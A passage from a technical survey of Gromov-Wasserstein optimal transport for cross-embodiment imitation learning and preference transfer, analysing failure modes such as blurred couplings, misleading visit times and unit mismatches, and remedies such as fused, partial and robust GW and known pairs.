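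The entropic solver can make this procedure go wrong in two ways. First, it can return the blurred average from every symmetric start, which looks like agreement between runs. A sign of this is that the cost falls sharply when the solver continues from the returned coupling with a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a little added noise. Second, Xu and Kanan found that, with nine points and a very small $\varepsilon$, numerical underflow turned the whole table into zeros. The program then reported a distance of zero, so the rule of keeping the lowest cost selected that run. Checking the row and column sums of each table prevents this error.

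An engineer can look for symmetries before the agent has produced any data by matching the demonstration to itself from random starts. The identity has cost 0, so any other match with a cost near 0 indicates a symmetry or near-symmetry of the demonstration. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one. Xu and Kanan give the example of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces and 12 corners. Sending each corner to the opposite one preserves all distances, but a random sample of the 479 million possible relabellings would almost certainly miss this map. They therefore recommend testing any symmetries the designer already knows, such as the one between a robot's left and right sides.

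## Degenerate matches: blurred couplings, misleading visit times and unsuitable distances

A coupling can mislead an agent even when no symmetry makes two matches equally good. The solver may blur the match, the time spent in each state may force weight onto the wrong partners, or the distances may not measure anything that matters for the task.

### What remains of a blurred match

As the strength $\varepsilon$ of entropic regularisation grows, the coupling approaches the uninformative table $p_iq_j$. Let $a_i$ be the mean distance from $x_i$ to the source points, $b_j$ the mean distance from $y_j$ to the target points, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ the averages of these means. For large $\varepsilon$, expanding the solver's update gives

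$$\Gamma_{ij} \approx p_i q_j\left(1 + \frac{4\,(a_i-\bar a)(b_j-\bar b)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The coupling depends only on the points' mean distances, not on the rest of the geometry. It gives slightly more weight to matching outlying points with outlying points and central points with central points. In the three-point example with $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula predicts that each source point sends between 32% and 35% of its weight to each target point. The solver's shares were between 31% and 36%.

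For imitation, suppose the coupling is completely uniform. The reward per visit to $y_j$ is then

$$-\big[V + (b_j-\bar a)^2 + v_j\big],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the expert's internal distances and $v_j$ is the variance of the distances from $y_j$ to the agent's states. The agent cannot change $V$. It does best in states whose distances to its other states are all close to the expert's average distance, so the reward favours states with typical distances. The demonstration influences the agent only through the number $\bar a$. An expert that visits 0, 1 and 3, one that visits 0, 2 and 3, and one that stays at 0 for two steps and then jumps to 3 all have $\bar a = 4/3$. They would all train the agent in the same way.

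This reward also pushes the agent away from a perfect copy. An agent that visits 0, 1 and 3, like the first expert, gets a total of −2.67, but shrinking the path to 4/7 of its length raises the total to −2.10. The published version of GWIL avoids this problem because its conditional gradient solver has no entropic term, but a version with the faster entropic solver would be prone to it.

PEARL does use the entropic solver. Take the source from the earlier label example, with two good trajectories 1 apart, two bad ones 3 apart, and a distance of 5 between the groups. This time, let the target have exactly the same distances, so that the right match is also the best one. If people ranked the source trajectories from best to worst, PEARL's vote between a good target trajectory and a bad one depends on $\varepsilon$ as follows:

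| $\varepsilon$ | Weight sent from good to good | Score for good over bad | Score for bad over good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.0578 | 0.0017 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.0254 | 0.0215 |
| 100 | 50.1% | 0.0235 | 0.0233 |

A modest increase in $\varepsilon$, from 10 to 20, can remove nearly all the information in the match. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the two scores differ by less than 1%, but PEARL's rescaling and threshold still turn them into a definite yes and a definite no. A solver that stops early can leave errors of 1% in the coupling's entries, which is enough to reverse the label.

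Without such errors, the labels at $\varepsilon = 100$ would still be right, but only because good trajectories are more central than bad ones in both tasks. When the good source trajectories are the central ones, a heavily blurred coupling labels the more central target trajectory in every pair as better.

Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical values of the ground cost. In this example, the average cost under the uniform table is 9.5, so following this advice gives a value near 10, which works. The GW cost grows with the square of the distances, so $\varepsilon$ must too.

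Blur is easy to detect from the table. Dividing the weights that one target point receives by their sum, then taking the exponential of their entropy, gives the point's effective number of partners. This number is 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 10$, close to the right group's size of two, and 4.0 at $\varepsilon = 20$, the value for a uniform table.

Another remedy, debiasing, corrects the cost instead of the coupling. It subtracts half the regularised cost of matching each setting to itself, so identical settings have a cost of zero. For ordinary transport, Zhu and colleagues note that without this correction the loss keeps pushing the agent even after it has matched its target. In the uniform limit, the debiased GW cost is $(\bar a-\bar b)^2$. The perfect copy now has a cost of 0 and the shortened path a cost of 0.33, so the agent no longer gains by shrinking its path. But any path with the right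 average distance also has a cost of 0. Debiasing also leaves the coupling as blurred as before, so it doesn't improve transferred labels.

### An agent that waits in the wrong place

A coupling must match all the weight in both settings, so the GW objective depends on the time spent in each state as well as on the distances.

Suppose an expert spends 20% of its time at the start and 80% at the goal, and the two places are 1 apart. The agent spends 80% of its time at the start and 20% at the goal. The best Gromov-Wasserstein coupling matches the agent's start to the expert's goal and the agent's goal to the expert's start. Distances and weights agree exactly, so the cost is 0. Every step the agent takes receives a reward of 0, the highest possible, including the steps it wastes at the start.

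If $m$ is the weight that goes from start to start and from goal to goal, the cost of any coupling in this example is $2m(1-m)$. Choosing the best coupling for each agent gives:

| Agent's time at the start | Lowest GW cost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.32 |

An untrained agent usually stays near the start, so it begins at the bottom of this table. The nearest minimum, at 80%, is the wrong one. To reach the right one, the agent would have to pass through 50%, where its reward is lower than if it had never moved.

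Random restarts don't expose this error. The expert's two states have different weights, so the only self-isometry that preserves weights is the identity, and the perfect match is unique. Every successful run of the solver returns the same wrong answer with a cost of 0.

Preference transfer can fail in the same way. Suppose 80% of the recorded source trajectories are successes, 80% of the target trajectories are failures, and both tasks have the same distances within and between the two groups. If the groups are tight, the coupling will match source successes to target failures and source failures to target successes, which reverses the labels. This is realistic because engineers often have good data for an old task and poor data for a new one.

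More detailed distances do not necessarily prevent a reversed match. Suppose the expert and the agent both visit positions 0, 1 and 3. The expert spends 80% of its time at 3 and the agent spends 80% at 0, and both split the rest equally between their other two positions. The reversed match has a cost of 0.18, even though some of the distances it pairs differ. Matching each position to itself as far as the visit times allow has a cost of 2.66, because the remaining 70% of the weight must still go from the expert's 3 to the agent's 0.

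A simple remedy is to count each distinct state once, however long the agent stays there. With equal weights, the right match in this example has a cost of 0 and the reversed one has a cost of 4/9. But equal weights discard information about duration, which matters when the task is to hold a pole upright. States in a continuous space also rarely repeat exactly, so an engineer would first have to group similar ones.

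### Leaving some weight unmatched

Partial GW relaxes the marginals directly. *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Chapel, Alaya and Gasso, 2020) lets each row and column of the coupling sum to at most its usual weight and fixes the total at a chosen share $s$. Its solver, a version of conditional gradient, adds a dummy point to each setting in every transport step to absorb the unmatched weight, then deletes the dummy row and column.

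Suppose an expert visits 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the agent copies it exactly, but a sensor error records the agent's first position as −100. Each position has weight 1/4. Ordinary GW gives the right match a cost of 3,750 and the completely reversed match a cost of 3,604.5. The false reading is far from everything else, so the objective prefers to match it to 7, the expert's most isolated position, and the other matches follow. One bad reading reverses the whole coupling. With partial GW, the result depends on $s$:

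| Share matched, $s$ | Best match |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reversed match |
| 3/4 | 1, 3 and 7 to themselves, at a cost of 0 |
| 1/2 | Many perfect matches, including 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 |
| 1/4 | Any single pair, at a cost of 0 |

With $s = 3/4$, partial GW leaves the error unmatched and finds the right match. With a smaller $s$, it matches too little. A single pair of points has no internal distances to compare, so its cost is always zero and it provides no evidence about the correspondence. Reducing $s$ never raises the lowest cost, so the lowest cost can't be used to choose $s$.

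Chapel and colleagues could choose $s$ in advance because they worked on positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program has examples of one class and must find more in a mixed collection. They set $s$ to the true proportion of that class in the collection. But an engineer rarely knows what share of an agent's episode has a counterpart in a demonstration.

Partial matching doesn't solve the 80/20 problem either. With $s = 0.8$, the coupling can match the expert's goal to the agent's start and nothing else, with an objective value of 0. The same is true in the three-position version. When one state in each setting has most of the weight, partial GW can transport all the required mass between those two states.

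In unbalanced GW, the optimisation also determines how much mass is matched. *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance* (Séjourné, Vialard and Peyré, 2020) replaces the fixed row and column sums with a penalty, of strength $\rho$, for departing from the original weights. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence applied to products of weights, because the GW objective also multiplies pairs of weights. A very large $\rho$ gives back ordinary GW.

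A small $\rho$ again leads to matching too little. Take a coupling with the right marginals and a GW cost of $E$, and allow it only to shrink as a whole. The objective is lowest when the total matched weight is

$$e^{-E/(4\rho)}.$$

For the agent that spends half its time at the start, $E$ is 0.42. The matched weight is 90% at $\rho = 1$, 35% at $\rho = 0.1$ and close to 0% at $\rho = 0.01$.

Séjourné and colleagues prove that their objective is zero exactly when an isometry preserves both distances and weights. This property is desirable for a distance, but in the 80/20 example the reversed match, which is wrong, satisfies the condition and so remains optimal for every $\rho$.

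The relaxation does help in two of their experiments. In one, the source was split evenly between an ellipse-like solid and a sphere in three dimensions, and the target was an ellipse and a square in the plane. When the target's proportions were 30/70 or 70/30, ordinary GW had to match part of one shape to the wrong partner, while unbalanced GW produced coherent matches. In the other, two crescent-shaped clusters contained outliers, and lowering $\rho$ reduced the outliers' influence until it disappeared.

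A third experiment compared two graphs that differed by small additions and changes. At $\rho = 1$, unbalanced GW correctly matched two branches and a cluster that ordinary GW had scattered. At $\rho = 0.1$, it left out fine details such as a small circle in the target. Partial GW either kept or removed a node, while unbalanced GW reduced weights gradually. These experiments use synthetic data and show the couplings as pictures, without an accuracy score, so they don't measure how often the method finds the right match.

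They also varied both parameters on a pair of graphs with two communities. Lowering $\rho$, which relaxes the marginals, left outliers unmatched and reduced matches between the wrong communities, but at $\varepsilon = 3$ the outliers were matched again even when $\rho$ was small. They explain that regularisation links points whose distances differ by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Relaxing the marginals therefore can't compensate for too much blur.

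In imitation, unmatched weight also distorts the reward. GWIL's reward for an agent step is the negative of the total cost of its matches, so a step with no matches gets 0, the maximum. With $s = 3/4$, an agent could spend a quarter of every episode doing something useless without losing any reward. A method with partial or unbalanced couplings would need a separate penalty for unmatched steps. Zhu and colleagues list a principled treatment of mismatched weight among the open problems for optimal transport in reinforcement learning.

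### Distances that measure the wrong thing

The GW objective treats the internal distances as correct, although they depend on choices of units and coordinates. Suppose two identical robots pass through three states, each described by a position and a velocity. They start at rest at position 0, pass position 1 while moving, and stop at position 4. The source log records velocity as distance per tenth of a second and the target log as distance per second:

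| | Start | Moving | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (position, velocity) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Target (position, velocity) | (0, 0) | (1, 10) | (4, 0) |

In the source, the start and the goal are the furthest apart, at a distance of 4. In the target, the moving state is more than 10 away from both, because the larger velocity numbers dominate the distance. The match with the lowest objective value, 21.2 compared with 28.3 for the correct match, gets every state wrong. It sends the source's start to the target's goal, the source's goal to the target's moving state, and the source's moving state to the target's start.

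Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the difference in units here, but it also gives coordinates that are irrelevant to the task the same spread as those that matter. Suppose three pairs of states have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 in the coordinates that matter, and an engineer adds 20 irrelevant coordinates with independent random values of standard deviation 1. These add 40 to each squared distance on average, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 6.4, 6.6 and 7. The added amount also varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 12.6, which is more than the difference of 8 between the smallest and largest original squared distances, so the coupling would depend mostly on noise.

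Chapel and colleagues describe GW as invariant to scaling, but in ordinary GW this holds only for the best coupling, and in partial GW even the best coupling can change. In the sensor example with $s = 3/4$, suppose we double the expert's positions to 0, 2, 6 and 14. The distances between the first three are now 2, 4 and 6, the same as those between the agent's positions at 1, 3 and 7. Partial GW therefore matches the expert's 0, 2 and 6 to the agent's 1, 3 and 7, each one position too late, with an objective of 0. The correct match has an objective of 7. An engineer who wants to leave weight unmatched must first put both settings on the same scale.

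One can test a match by doubling the weight of one coordinate at a time and recomputing the coupling. If a reasonable change of units changes the goal's match, the original match depended more on the units than on the behaviour. This test requires no labels, but a match that passes it can still be wrong. Some methods instead learn the distance from information about the task.

### Limiting the effect of bad data

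Corrupted readings damage GW matching because the objective squares differences in distance. In the sensor example, moving the false reading ten times as far away would make the objective 100 times larger for the right match. *Outlier-Robust Gromov-Wasserstein for Graph Data* (2023) attributes this sensitivity to the fixed marginals, which force the coupling to match outliers. Its method lets the marginals change so that outliers receive less weight.

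Chakrabarty, Basu and Das (2024), in *On Robust Cross Domain Alignment*, argue that relaxing the marginals can discard information in the distances and doesn't suit problems where only one setting has corrupted data. Imitation is often such a problem, for instance when a camera tracks a human demonstrator and the agent runs in a simulator with exact states.

One of their alternatives, Tukey GW, keeps the marginals and limits the penalty by replacing any difference in distance larger than a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$ in the sensor example, the false reading contributes the same amount whichever position it is matched to, so the other three positions determine which match is better. The objective is 9.4 for the right match and 11.6 for the reversed one. A smoother version, Huber GW, uses a squared penalty for small differences and a linear one for large differences.

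Another option is to cap the distances before comparing them. This is simple, but it can leave the error in place. If we cap every distance in the sensor example at 7, the false reading is still the agent's most isolated position, and the reversed match has a lower cost (3.5) than the right one (6.5).

If arbitrary points replace a share $\alpha$ of the weight in one setting, the Tukey GW distance exceeds the clean GW distance by at most $\tau\sqrt{\alpha}$. This bound assumes squared differences and a definition that halves the distance. With 4% contamination the limit is $0.2\tau$, however extreme the replacement points are. There is no similar lower bound, because a very low threshold $\tau$ makes the distance small for any two settings.

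To test these methods, Chakrabarty and colleagues matched two-dimensional outlines of a cat and a heart, each with 500 points. They replaced between 2% and 16% of the cat's points with draws from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, and repeated each test 100 times. They set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of the differences in distance for Tukey GW, and at the median plus three times the average deviation from the median for Huber GW.

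The cost under Tukey GW changed least as contamination increased. Huber GW was about as stable as partial GW. Unbalanced GW was less stable, and so was fused GW, whose ordinary transport cost is also sensitive to outliers. But the test measured only the cost, and it compared a cat with a heart, which have no correct match. Judging how similar two shapes are requires a stable cost, but a stable cost doesn't show that points were still matched correctly, and rewards and transferred labels depend on those matches.

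The same limitation applies to the strongest theoretical result. In *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, Gong, Nietert and Goldfeld (2025) study how well any method can estimate the clean GW cost from contaminated distributions. They prove that partial GW, which trims a share of the weight, achieves the best possible worst-case error when the contaminated distributions are fully known and comes close to it with finite samples. This supports using partial GW to measure similarity, but the result is about the cost, not the coupling.

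Chakrabarty and colleagues also used capped or trimmed distances in neural networks that translate one kind of image into another. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The robust version scored 262.48 and the ordinary one 304.39 when translating noisy handwritten digits into the style of a second collection with a different image size. A robust network scored 152.65 when putting the texture of oranges on noisy pictures of apples, slightly better than the ordinary network's 154.74 on clean pictures. These networks learn explicit maps, so the results are only indirect evidence about couplings.

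Thresholds also increase the amount of computation, because the shortcut that reduces the cost table to two matrix products relies on the plain squared difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that Huber GW can use the same shortcut, but their split has different terms above and below the threshold, so no single split covers the whole table.

In reinforcement learning, a strange state in the agent's episode is often real behaviour rather than a sensor error. When an agent wanders far from anything resembling the demonstration, the penalty should fall as it returns, but Tukey GW gives the same penalty at every distance beyond the threshold. Pointwise divergences saturate in the same way, which made them unhelpful early in training. A threshold is therefore safer for recorded data, where no agent learns from the penalty, than for the episodes of an agent that is still exploring.

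## Adding information that singles out the intended match

To choose between two matches that preserve the distances equally well, we need information that the distances don't contain, such as the order of events, variables that both robots record, or a few known matching pairs. Using the order of events requires no extra data, because every recorded trajectory already includes it.

### Matching in order

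Zhu and colleagues point out that time can enter a transport method in three places: the objects it matches, the cost, and the set of couplings it allows. Cohen, Luise and colleagues used the third option in *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces* (2021), which combines the GW objective with dynamic time warping.

The coupling becomes a path through the table of steps. It starts by matching the first steps of the demonstration and the episode, and ends by matching their last steps. Each move along the path advances one step in the demonstration, in the episode, or in both. A step can have several matches, and the row and column sums are unconstrained. The cost is the sum of squared differences in distance over all pairs of matches on the path. If we fix one copy of the path, the cost of the other copy can be written as an ordinary cost table, and dynamic programming finds the lowest-cost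 path through it. The full problem can still have local minima.

Time warping does not allow a reversed match. In the earlier GWIL example, the expert moved through 0, 1 and 3, and an agent that moved through 0, 2 and 3 had a GW cost of 0. Their distances agree only when the order is reversed, so the agent's cost with time warping is above 0.

Time warping also corrects the match for an agent that waits in the wrong place. Suppose the expert spends two steps at the start and eight at the goal, while the agent spends eight at the start and two at the goal. Ordinary GW matches the agent's start to the expert's goal. A warping path matches start with start and goal with goal, at a cost of 0. But the path ignores how long each robot stays anywhere, so the agent still has no reason to leave earlier. It would get the same perfect score if it reached the goal only on its last step.

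Order rules out time reversal but not left-right reflection. An agent that moves through 0, −1 and −3 has the same distances between its positions as the expert, in the same order. GWIL's walker could therefore still run backwards, with its first step matched to the cheetah's first and its last to the cheetah's last.

The path rule also assumes that both recordings begin and end at corresponding moments and that the task has a fixed order. However, two robots laying the same table may put down the fork and the glass in different orders. The rule does not apply directly to PEARL, because a collection of trajectories has no inherent order.

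### Variables that both settings record

Two robots with different joints often have some variables in common. Both logs may contain the position of the object they handle, whether a gripper is closed, or the direction of travel in the room. Fused Gromov-Wasserstein, which Vayer and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds an ordinary ground cost on such features:

$$\min_\Gamma\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} c(a_i,b_j)\,\Gamma_{ij} + \alpha\,E(\Gamma).$$

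Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features of source point $x_i$ and target point $y_j$, $c$ is the cost of matching different features, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives plain GW, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary transport on the features alone.

In the symmetric example, both settings have points at 0, 1.5 and 3, and the identity and the reversal both have a GW cost of 0. If the point at 0 is labeled "start" and the point at 3 "goal" in each setting, and a match between different labels costs 1, the identity still costs 0. The reversal costs $\tfrac23(1-\alpha)$ because it puts two thirds of the weight on mismatched labels, so any $\alpha$ below 1 breaks the tie. It does so from the solver's first step, because the labels make the columns for 0 and 3 in the first cost table different, while under plain GW they were identical.

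Adding a feature breaks a symmetry only if the symmetry changes the feature's value. A walker's torso height is the same whether it runs forwards or backwards, so adding the height would not resolve GWIL's ambiguity between the two, whereas adding the direction of travel would. PrefO2O's learned space could supply such a feature without new data.

The feature term can also correct the match when visit times are misleading, if it has enough weight. Let the start and the goal be 1 apart again, with an expert that spends 20% of its time at the start. The lowest cost for different agents is:

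| Agent's time at the start | Plain GW | Fused GW, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the false minimum at 80% disappears and the cost falls all the way from 100% to 20%, so an agent that starts motionless has an incentive to keep moving towards the expert's behaviour.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 80% agent's best match is still the reversed one, which has an objective value of 0.50, lower than the right match's 0.54. The right match is best only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.45. That limit depends on the units of distance, because the GW term grows with the square of the distances and the feature term doesn't. If the log records the two places as 10 apart instead of 1, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.01. An engineer who copies a value of $\alpha$ from another project may therefore give the features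 too little weight to affect the match, without noticing.

Adding features does little to reduce the blur in the coupling. In the three-point example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, each end sends about 35% of its weight to the correct end and 33% to the wrong one. If the features are good enough to determine the match, ordinary transport on the features would find it without the local minima of the GW term, so a study of fused GW should include ordinary transport as a baseline.

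### Comparing sixteen robot bodies

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, apply fused GW to the robots' bodies instead of their behaviour. They train one policy on recorded data from 16 simulated walking robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. An update that helps one robot can harm another. On a dataset with 70% of its steps from early, unskilled training, joint training raised one four-legged robot's return from 14 to 52 but cut one two-legged robot's return from 79 to 1.

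They draw each body as a graph whose nodes are the torso, joints and feet. The internal distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest route between them, and the shared features describe each part's position relative to the torso and its control settings. With $\alpha = 0.5$, computing the fused GW distance for all 120 pairs of robots took about 0.8 seconds. Robots with similar bodies tended to need compatible policy updates, with a correlation of 0.63 over the pairs. (The pairs share robots, so they are not 120 independent observations.)

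A clustering algorithm then divides the robots into groups, and training updates the policy one group at a time. The critic still learns from all the robots together. On the 70% dataset, Abe and colleagues report these average returns:

| Policy updates | Mean return |
|---|---|
| All robots together | 37.57 |
| Random groups | 38.73 |
| Groups by type of body, chosen by hand | 34.45 |
| Groups by fused GW distance | 51.98 |
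| All robots together, with as many updates as the grouped version | 44.20 |

Grouping improved the return by 14.41, but it also updates the policy several times per batch. When the ungrouped version gets the same number of updates, the advantage falls to 7.78, so nearly half the gain came from the extra updates. The remaining gain is still well above what random groups achieved. Grouping made almost no difference on expert data (63.52 against 63.39), where ungrouped training already worked.

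These tests show that the fused distance groups robots better than a count of legs does. They don't compare it with the feature cost alone or the graph distance alone, so we can't tell whether the fusion matters. They also don't evaluate correspondences, because the method keeps the distance and discards the coupling. If swapping a robot's left and right legs gives a second match with the same cost, the distance is unaffected, but an agent that uses the match to copy a step could move the wrong leg.

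### A few known pairs

A person who knows that a particular source state corresponds to a particular target state can give the solver that pair. Gu, Yang and colleagues developed this idea in *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (2022). Their method forces each known pair to match and penalizes matches between other points whose relations to the known points differ.

The simplest version of such a method describes each point by its distances to the known points in its own setting. Suppose the source points are 0, 1 and 3, the target points are 10, 12 and 13, and we know that 0 corresponds to 13 and 3 to 10. The source point 1 is at distances 1 and 2 from 0 and 3, and the target point 12 is at the same distances from 13 and 10. Comparing these lists of distances gives a ground cost between the two settings before any matching begins. Ordinary transport can use this cost, and every local minimum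 is then global. A few known pairs can therefore supply the ground cost that the pendulum and the cartpole lacked, provided that distances in the two settings are comparable.

Few known pairs are needed when the symmetry is geometric. On a line, one pair rules out the reversed match unless it is the pair of midpoints. Two rings of nine evenly spaced hues have 18 perfect matches. Knowing one pair of hues leaves two of these, and knowing a second pair leaves one. If two isometric sets of points lie in $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ pairs determine the match as long as the points in them don't all lie in a smaller flat subspace, so at most three pairs are needed in a plane and four in three dimensions.

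The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. When matching the corners of a square, fixing the matches of two neighbouring corners leaves only one perfect match, but fixing those of two opposite corners leaves two, because reflecting the square across the diagonal through them moves neither. A better approach is therefore to find the tied matches first, by restarting the solver, and then ask a person about a point where those matches differ.

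For preference transfer, fixing one pair in advance can correct every label. In the earlier PEARL example, the inverted matches have a lower cost than the right ones. Fixing one good source trajectory to one good target trajectory excludes all the inverted matches, and the lowest-cost matches that remain have a cost of 1 and give the right labels. Fixing a good trajectory to a bad one would do as much harm, because it would exclude all the right matches.

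Someone who can't name a matching pair may still be able to compare two target trajectories. If two tied matches predict opposite preferences for those trajectories, the person's answer indicates which match is intended. If an annotator errs 10% of the time, independently on each question, the majority answer over five such comparisons is wrong less than 1% of the time. This requires far less labelling than a whole new task, but it gives up PEARL's aim of using no target labels.

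Known pairs don't correct for misleading visit times. Suppose the expert spends 20% of its time at the start and the rest at the goal, while the agent spends 80% at the start. Even if the two starts are known to match, the coupling can put at most 20% of the total weight on that pair. The other 60% at the agent's start must go to the expert's goal, unless unbalanced GW leaves it unmatched.

Fixing a known pair also doesn't correct mismatched units. In the example of two identical robots whose logs record velocity in different units, even with the source's start fixed to the target's start, the right match of the other two states has a higher GW cost (28.3) than the wrong one (21.4). The solver would need a second fixed pair, which would determine the third because the example has only three states.

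### Learning the distances

If the available distances are unsuitable, a network can learn new ones. Two 2026 robotics papers describe such a step in terms of GW.

*LAST*, which uses GW only to guide its design, changes how a robot policy represents motions. A gripper's movements combine rotations with translations, and they don't add like ordinary vectors. The method therefore describes each pose relative to the starting pose with six numbers that add approximately like vectors when motions are small. It fits a smooth curve to these numbers, picks the nearest of 1,024 prototype motions, and whitens the remainder, which means rescaling it to have about the same spread in every direction.

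In the ablations, average success on four groups of simulated manipulation tasks was 93.4% for the discrete version of the method, 90.5% without the six-number representation and 89.9% without whitening. Removing the training to predict discrete motion codes had a larger effect, lowering success at closing a zip bag on a physical robot from 57% to 22%. These results are useful evidence about coordinates and scaling, but none of the tests measured whether the GW distance between motions and language features shrank, or whether that would explain the gain.

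In a method that does compute a GW coupling, whitening can also create the symmetries that make a match ambiguous, as can the loss term that pulls PrefO2O's vectors towards a normal distribution. *LAST* avoids this ambiguity because its demonstrations already pair each image and instruction with the motion that followed.

*UniOMA* (Zu, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2026) trains on a GW loss to align the sensors of a single robot, such as its camera, force sensor and joint readings, rather than two different bodies. It starts from a contrastive loss, which trains one network per sensor to give similar features to readings from the same moment and dissimilar features to readings from different moments. This loss needs paired readings, but it doesn't compare the similarities within one sensor's data with those within another's.

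The GW term adds that requirement. For each batch, the method builds a separate table for each sensor, containing the similarities between that sensor's readings. It then computes a GW barycentre, a consensus table with the smallest weighted sum of GW distances to the sensors' tables. The loss pulls each sensor's learned similarities towards this consensus, and training also adjusts the sensors' weights.

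Adding the GW term to three contrastive methods improved results in 20 of 21 comparisons. Some gains were large. With one method, the score for retrieving an object's sound from its image rose from 0.13 to 0.79. Other gains were small, and one retrieval score fell from 0.21 to 0.15. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the success rate was 96.6% with the GW term, 92.2% with the contrastive loss alone and 90.8% without alignment.

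To find out whether GW itself was responsible, Zu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making the similarities agree. One test trained a predictor of the gripper's orientation on the features of one sensor and applied it unchanged to another. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average:

| Added to the contrastive loss | Camera, force, depth | Camera, force, gripper pose |
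|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.228 ± 0.258 | 0.283 ± 0.130 |
| Match to the sensors' average similarity table | 0.194 ± 0.188 | 0.373 ± 0.044 |
| GW between pairs of sensors | 0.366 ± 0.034 | 0.314 ± 0.028 |
| GW to the consensus table | 0.396 ± 0.175 | 0.390 ± 0.090 |

The full method has the highest mean on both datasets, but its lead over the best alternative is 0.030 on one and 0.017 on the other, far less than the variation between training runs. Zu and colleagues acknowledge that simpler losses did slightly better on some measures of structure. There is good evidence that preserving similarities helps, but weak evidence that doing so requires a GW coupling.

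This is expected with paired data. If the tenth camera reading and the tenth force reading come from the same moment, the right coupling is already known, and one can compare the two similarity tables entry by entry. A coupling is more useful when the sensors record at different rates. Zu and colleagues halved the number of readings from one sensor at a time, and the GW term still improved accuracy over the contrastive loss alone. They don't report results for the simpler losses in that test.

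The GW term also didn't compensate for wrong pairs. When the images in 75% of the training samples were replaced with images from other samples, $R^2$ fell to −0.26 on the first dataset and −1.44 on the second, both worse than predicting the average. With fixed rather than learned sensor weights, it fell further, to −0.58 and −2.17. The network had learned most of its correspondence from the pairs, and the internal similarities could not restore it.

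### Pairs from robot models

For many robot arms, software can produce correct pairs in large numbers. *UniLatent* (2026) does this for policies that act on camera images, without a GW term or a coupling. A simulator places the source arm's gripper at a chosen position and orientation, then solves for the joint angles that give the target arm's gripper the same pose. It renders an image of each arm in the same scene, from the same camera. The two images form a pair because the gripper poses match, even if the arms' joints differ.

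The method uses about 100,000 such pairs, plus 10,000 task-specific ones in the main simulation tests. A frozen image network encodes the target images, and a second network learns to give each source image the same features as its paired target image. The policy then learns from source demonstrations encoded by the second network and runs on the target arm using images encoded by the frozen one.

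The simulated tests transferred policies from one arm to two others on three tasks: closing a box, putting a cup into a bowl and pushing a ball into a goal. Each policy learned from 300 source demonstrations and none from the target. Averaged over the six transfers, the success rates were:

| Method | Success on the target arms |
|---|---|
| Policy transferred without adaptation | 1.5% |
| One pretrained image network for both arms, no pairs | 11.8% |
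| Source images translated into images of the target arm | 44.5% |
| *UniLatent* | 76.0% |

On the source arm, the last three methods averaged 93%. The jump from 11.8% to 76.0% is the best measure of what the pairs contribute, because both methods use the same kind of network and policy. The image-translation method also relies on the paired renderings, so its lower score is due to going through images rather than to lacking a correspondence. The choice of poses also affected success on the box task, which was 93% and 81% on the two target arms when the pairs concentrated on poses that occur in manipulation, but 60% and 32% when they covered the workspace without that constraint.

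On physical arms, the policies also received ten target demonstrations per task. They succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts, against 11 of 30 for policies trained on those ten demonstrations alone. An earlier image-translation method succeeded in 23 of 30, and a difference of four attempts could easily be due to chance.

Pairing by gripper pose removes most of the failures of GW matching in one step. A gripper on the left of the table and one on the right have different poses, so a reflected match can't arise. Visit times play no part, because the simulator chooses the poses, and the match can't blur, because every image has exactly one partner. GWIL's experiments used different tasks, so there is no direct comparison of results. The requirements are easier to compare:

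| | GWIL | *UniLatent* |
|---|---|---|
| Source demonstrations | One | 300 per task in simulation, 61 to 150 on physical arms |
| Practice in the target setting | Many episodes | None in simulation, ten demonstrations per task on physical arms |
| Knowledge of the bodies | A distance within each setting | Models of both arms and a solver for their joint angles |
| Actions | Any, with a distance between them | The same gripper commands for both arms |

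The last two rows limit where the method applies. All the arms in the tests had seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and both robots needed to reach the same places. A cheetah and a two-legged walker have no gripper pose in common, nor do a pendulum and a cartpole. To use *UniLatent* on humanoids, dexterous hands or mobile robots, someone would have to write further rules about which poses correspond.

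A simulator can supply the match between two robot arms with known models, so there is little reason to infer it from internal distances. Without such a common reference, a GW coupling can still propose a match, and a person can check it on the few states or trajectories where the tied candidate matches disagree.
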